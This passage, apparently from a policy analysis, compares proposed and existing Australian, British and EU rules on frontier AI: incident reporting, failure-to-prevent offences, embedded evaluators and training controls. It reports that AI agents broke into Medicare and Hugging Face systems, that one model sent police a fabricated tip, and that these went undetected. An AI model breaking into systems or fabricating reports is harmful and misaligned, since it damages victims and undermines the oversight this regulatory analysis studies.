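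Accepting a recommendation to consider a rule does not create the rule. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) makes this point about the reporting duty, and it applies equally to the proposed offence. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says at one point that the government has accepted the creation of a new crime, but the recommendation, as quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), is only that agencies "consider options".

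One option is a failure-to-prevent offence, which would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the model to break in, a requirement that is the main obstacle to using ordinary hacking laws. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

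Australia already has an offence of this kind for bribery. Under a law in force since September 2024, a company is guilty if an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company shows that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Putting the burden of proof on the company would matter even more for AI, because nearly all the evidence about how a laboratory confines and monitors its models is held by the laboratory itself.

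The offence could apply to developers that the six duties don't cover, since it depends on harm in Australia rather than on sales there. It follows the reasoning of the *Lotus* case, which allowed Turkey to try a French officer for deaths on a Turkish ship. But a court can easily collect a fine only from a company with money or business within its reach, so the offence would worry OpenAI more than a small foreign laboratory with neither.

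OpenAI is unlikely to face legal punishment for the June break-in. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the police had not tested whether the agent broke the law. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

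### Rewarding companies that report

A law that punishes break-ins and also requires companies to report them can give a company reason to hide them. Suppose the fine for a break-in is $50 million, the extra fine for hiding it is $200 million, and the victim has a one-in-ten chance of finding out without the company's help. Reporting costs $50 million, while hiding costs $25 million on average. The extra fine would have to exceed $450 million to make reporting cheaper.

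The alternative is what Australian lawyers call limited-use protection, which restricts how regulators may use a company's report against it. Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended extending this protection, first in a letter to Albanese on 12 October and again in its final report. The government's list of six duties does not mention it, but the government accepted the review's recommendation to explore something similar. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the protection recommended in the final report would stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of what it had to tell them about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate for themselves.

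That compromise is fairer when investigators can find evidence elsewhere. Services Australia never noticed its intruder, and OpenAI held the records of the training run. An independent investigation of such a case might find little, so the protection would come close to immunity. The committee's proposal therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor training, with penalties for inadequate monitoring even if nothing has gone wrong. Monitoring is also necessary because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

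### Evaluators for laboratories abroad

The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations. It envisages independent evaluators working inside the leading laboratories with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. These evaluators could watch a model for risks during training and internal use, which a test of the finished product would catch too late.

Australia cannot send inspectors into a Californian office without the company's consent or American help. According to Piper Alderman, the committee suggests that a company training its models abroad could satisfy these rules with the help of the international network of AI safety institutes and similar bodies. For example, a British or American institute might examine the laboratory, and Australia might accept its findings. The developer would then not have to host a separate team for every country that buys its model. This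 arrangement would also resemble the revised American shrimp rule, which accepted other countries' programmes if they protected turtles equally well.

Britain's AI Security Institute already shares methods with bodies in the world's major economies through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Britain's science ministry, which described the network when Britain and Australia made a pact on AI security in May (DSIT, 2026). Sharing methods requires much less of a developer than admitting evaluators to its offices. The British institute has no legal power to enter a laboratory and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. Australia could require a company to admit the British evaluators before selling in Australia, but it would still need Britain to provide the staff and the company's permission to share any confidential findings.

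The Australian committee treats training on Australian soil differently. It wants companies to give the Australian Signals Directorate, the electronic intelligence agency, early access to new models as a condition of training frontier models in the country. Australia would be a home country for that training, so its authority would be clear. The condition would also give companies a reason to train elsewhere, although the committee supports investment in data centres.

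The final report also notes that Australia can lose access to advanced models and chips because of suppliers' decisions or foreign export controls, even those of close allies. It therefore recommends building up Australian expertise, including in adapting models whose weights are public. If that expertise gave Australian users a tolerable substitute for a developer's models, the government would lose less by excluding that developer for refusing its terms.

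### What Britain has proposed

Britain has one of the world's strongest AI testing institutes but no law on the safety of frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's framework. They include insufficient controls on internal deployment, training and containment, and the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, require incident reports and halt a deployment. The committee also wants stronger safeguards before irreversible releases, such as the publication of a model's weights.

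The committee goes beyond the usual scope of product regulation by including internal deployment and training. It writes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, learn about incidents, or get a company to act when the two disagree about a model's safety. It proposes targeted rules together with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for people who are harmed, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

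The committee also acknowledges that most advanced models come from companies in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". British controls on training would apply to work done in Britain, including at the London laboratories of Google DeepMind, which is American-owned. To regulate training in California, Parliament would have to set conditions on access to the British market, as Australia plans to do for its own. The committee deals mainly with domestic measures in its report, and has opened a separate inquiry into how Britain could secure a global convention in 2027.

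Around the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact has four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

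These guardrails would cover development anywhere in the G20, including the two countries where most of it happens. Burnham is especially concerned about AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement, a risk that comes from development rather than sales. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in November that he opposed outside regulation of AI, so a text that the United States accepts may do little to constrain its companies. For now, Burnham has asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. He has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help Australia with offshore laboratories.

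The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the British legislation furthest along, focuses on protecting likely victims. It would require essential services, such as health, energy and water, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres and managed IT providers. It could improve the protection of a foreign model's weights while a copy is in a British data centre. But it would not require an American developer to tell a British hospital that the developer's AI agent had broken into its systems, and the hospital could not report an attack it had not noticed. The Australian case involved a government service, but the British government has promised only to review whether the new rules should cover its own services.

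### How far European law reaches

The European Union's is the only one of these general regimes for frontier AI already in force. Its AI Act excludes most research and testing before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 also applies to the development of the most capable models once their makers sell them in Europe. Developers must assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 calculations.

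How much internal use this covers depends on what counts as the same model. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, issued guidelines in July 2025 that count all versions a developer derives from the same large pre-training run, the main and most expensive stage of training, as one model. An unreleased version of a model already on sale in Europe could fall under Article 55, even if the developer used it only in California. A model from a separate run that the company never sold would probably not be covered.

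Under the Act's preamble, a developer that builds its own model into a product on the market has also placed the model on the market. There is an exception for models used only for internal processes that are not essential to serving others and do not affect people's rights. This exception might exclude the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which OpenAI never meant to release. Europe's rule therefore applies to foreign development, but mainly when a model has some connection to a product.

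The Commission has asked developers to follow a voluntary code of practice on how to meet these duties. Under the code, a company should plan its defences against outside criminals and its own insiders, and send the Commission a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. The code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, including two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia about the Medicare break-in on 10 September. If a five-day limit had applied, it would have had to report the break-in by about 17 August, counting from the latest date on which it could have recorded the incident.

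Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. A change to training costs a developer the same however many countries demand it, so basing the fine on worldwide turnover gives the Commission more influence than basing it on local sales would. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion, more than the cost of the hypothetical $1 billion safety measure. Australia has promised "significant penalties" without saying how it would calculate them. If it fined companies in proportion to their Australian sales, it would have much less influence over training.

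### The measures compared

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it governs | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 55 | In force | Reporting and conduct | Models on sale in the EU, including earlier stages of their development |
| EU: code of practice | In force, voluntary | Reporting and conduct | The same models, for companies that sign |
| Australia: six duties | Announced, no bill published | Reporting and conduct | Development and deployment by companies operating in Australia |
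| Australia: failure to prevent | Under consideration | Conduct | Probably harm in Australia, wherever the developer is |
| Australia: embedded evaluators | Recommended by committee | Access for evaluators | Foreign laboratories, through safety institutes |
| Australia: early access for intelligence agency | Recommended by committee | Access to models | Companies that train frontier models in Australia |
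| Britain: controls on internal use and training | Gap identified by committee | Conduct | Work in Britain; work abroad only through market conditions |
| Britain: Manchester Compact | Proposed to the G20 | Reporting and conduct | Development in any country that agrees |
| Britain: cyber security bill | Before Parliament | Reporting and conduct | Essential services, data centres and IT providers, not AI developers as such |

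Reporting rules cost developers less than rules about training, but their benefits are less likely to reach other countries. A company can notify Australia within a day and Brazil after three months, but if it isolates a training run properly, it protects both countries. An Australian rule requiring isolation could therefore help Brazilians without any action by Brazil, while an Australian reporting rule would help them only if the company chose to notify everyone or the incident affected Australia too.

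Importing countries understandably begin with reporting, because each country benefits from its own rule and the developer can comply without changing its research. But reports come only after a break-in. To prevent break-ins, Australia would need the duty to secure development, which is the most expensive part of its proposal and the hardest for its regulator to check from Sydney.

### What developers have changed, and why

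OpenAI made many changes in 2026, but most of them cannot have been a response to these rules. It began improving its monitoring and reviewing past training runs after the attack on Hugging Face in July, nearly four months before Albanese announced the six duties.

OpenAI postponed a new model for safety reasons a few days after the Australian break-in became public, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which draws on the BBC. The company had also just disclosed that its agents had misbehaved on US government websites, so the timing does not show that pressure from Australia caused the delay.

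Australia did affect how OpenAI dealt with it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded to Albanese that the company had problems with its protocols. OpenAI also apologised publicly and, like Anthropic, supported a duty to report incidents. The Australian market may have made both companies more willing to cooperate, but so may embarrassment, and neither was facing exclusion from that market. A reporting duty also asks much less of them than Australian controls on training would, and a common duty would bind their competitors too.

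TechRadar gives another reason not to attribute the slow notice to Australia only to indifference to foreigners. American victims can wait a long time too, because companies often don't know what their agents have done. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

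When the Australian committee's final report recommended "employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, Anthropic had already promised outside evaluators the kind of access its own staff have. If Australia legislated, Anthropic could no longer withdraw or narrow that promise without risking a penalty. The law would change more at companies that had made no such promise.

European law has had the longest time to work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code of practice in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign. The signatures show that a large market can get foreign companies to accept duties about how they develop AI. They are weaker evidence that those companies now train models differently, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks before the code existed, and its drafters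 built on such frameworks. Signing also did not prevent OpenAI's monitoring and containment from failing in the summer of 2026.

A company may also respond to European rules by holding back a product. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer the EU its next models that handle images as well as text, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Its main concern then was data protection. The decision left Europeans without the product while Meta kept developing it.

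The American order against Anthropic in June had a much clearer effect. The company strengthened its safeguards and promised the government wider access to future models. No importing country has yet obtained comparable changes by setting conditions on access to its market. Australia's proposed law could be a better test if Parliament passes it and a developer has to choose between making an expensive change to its training and losing the right to operate there.
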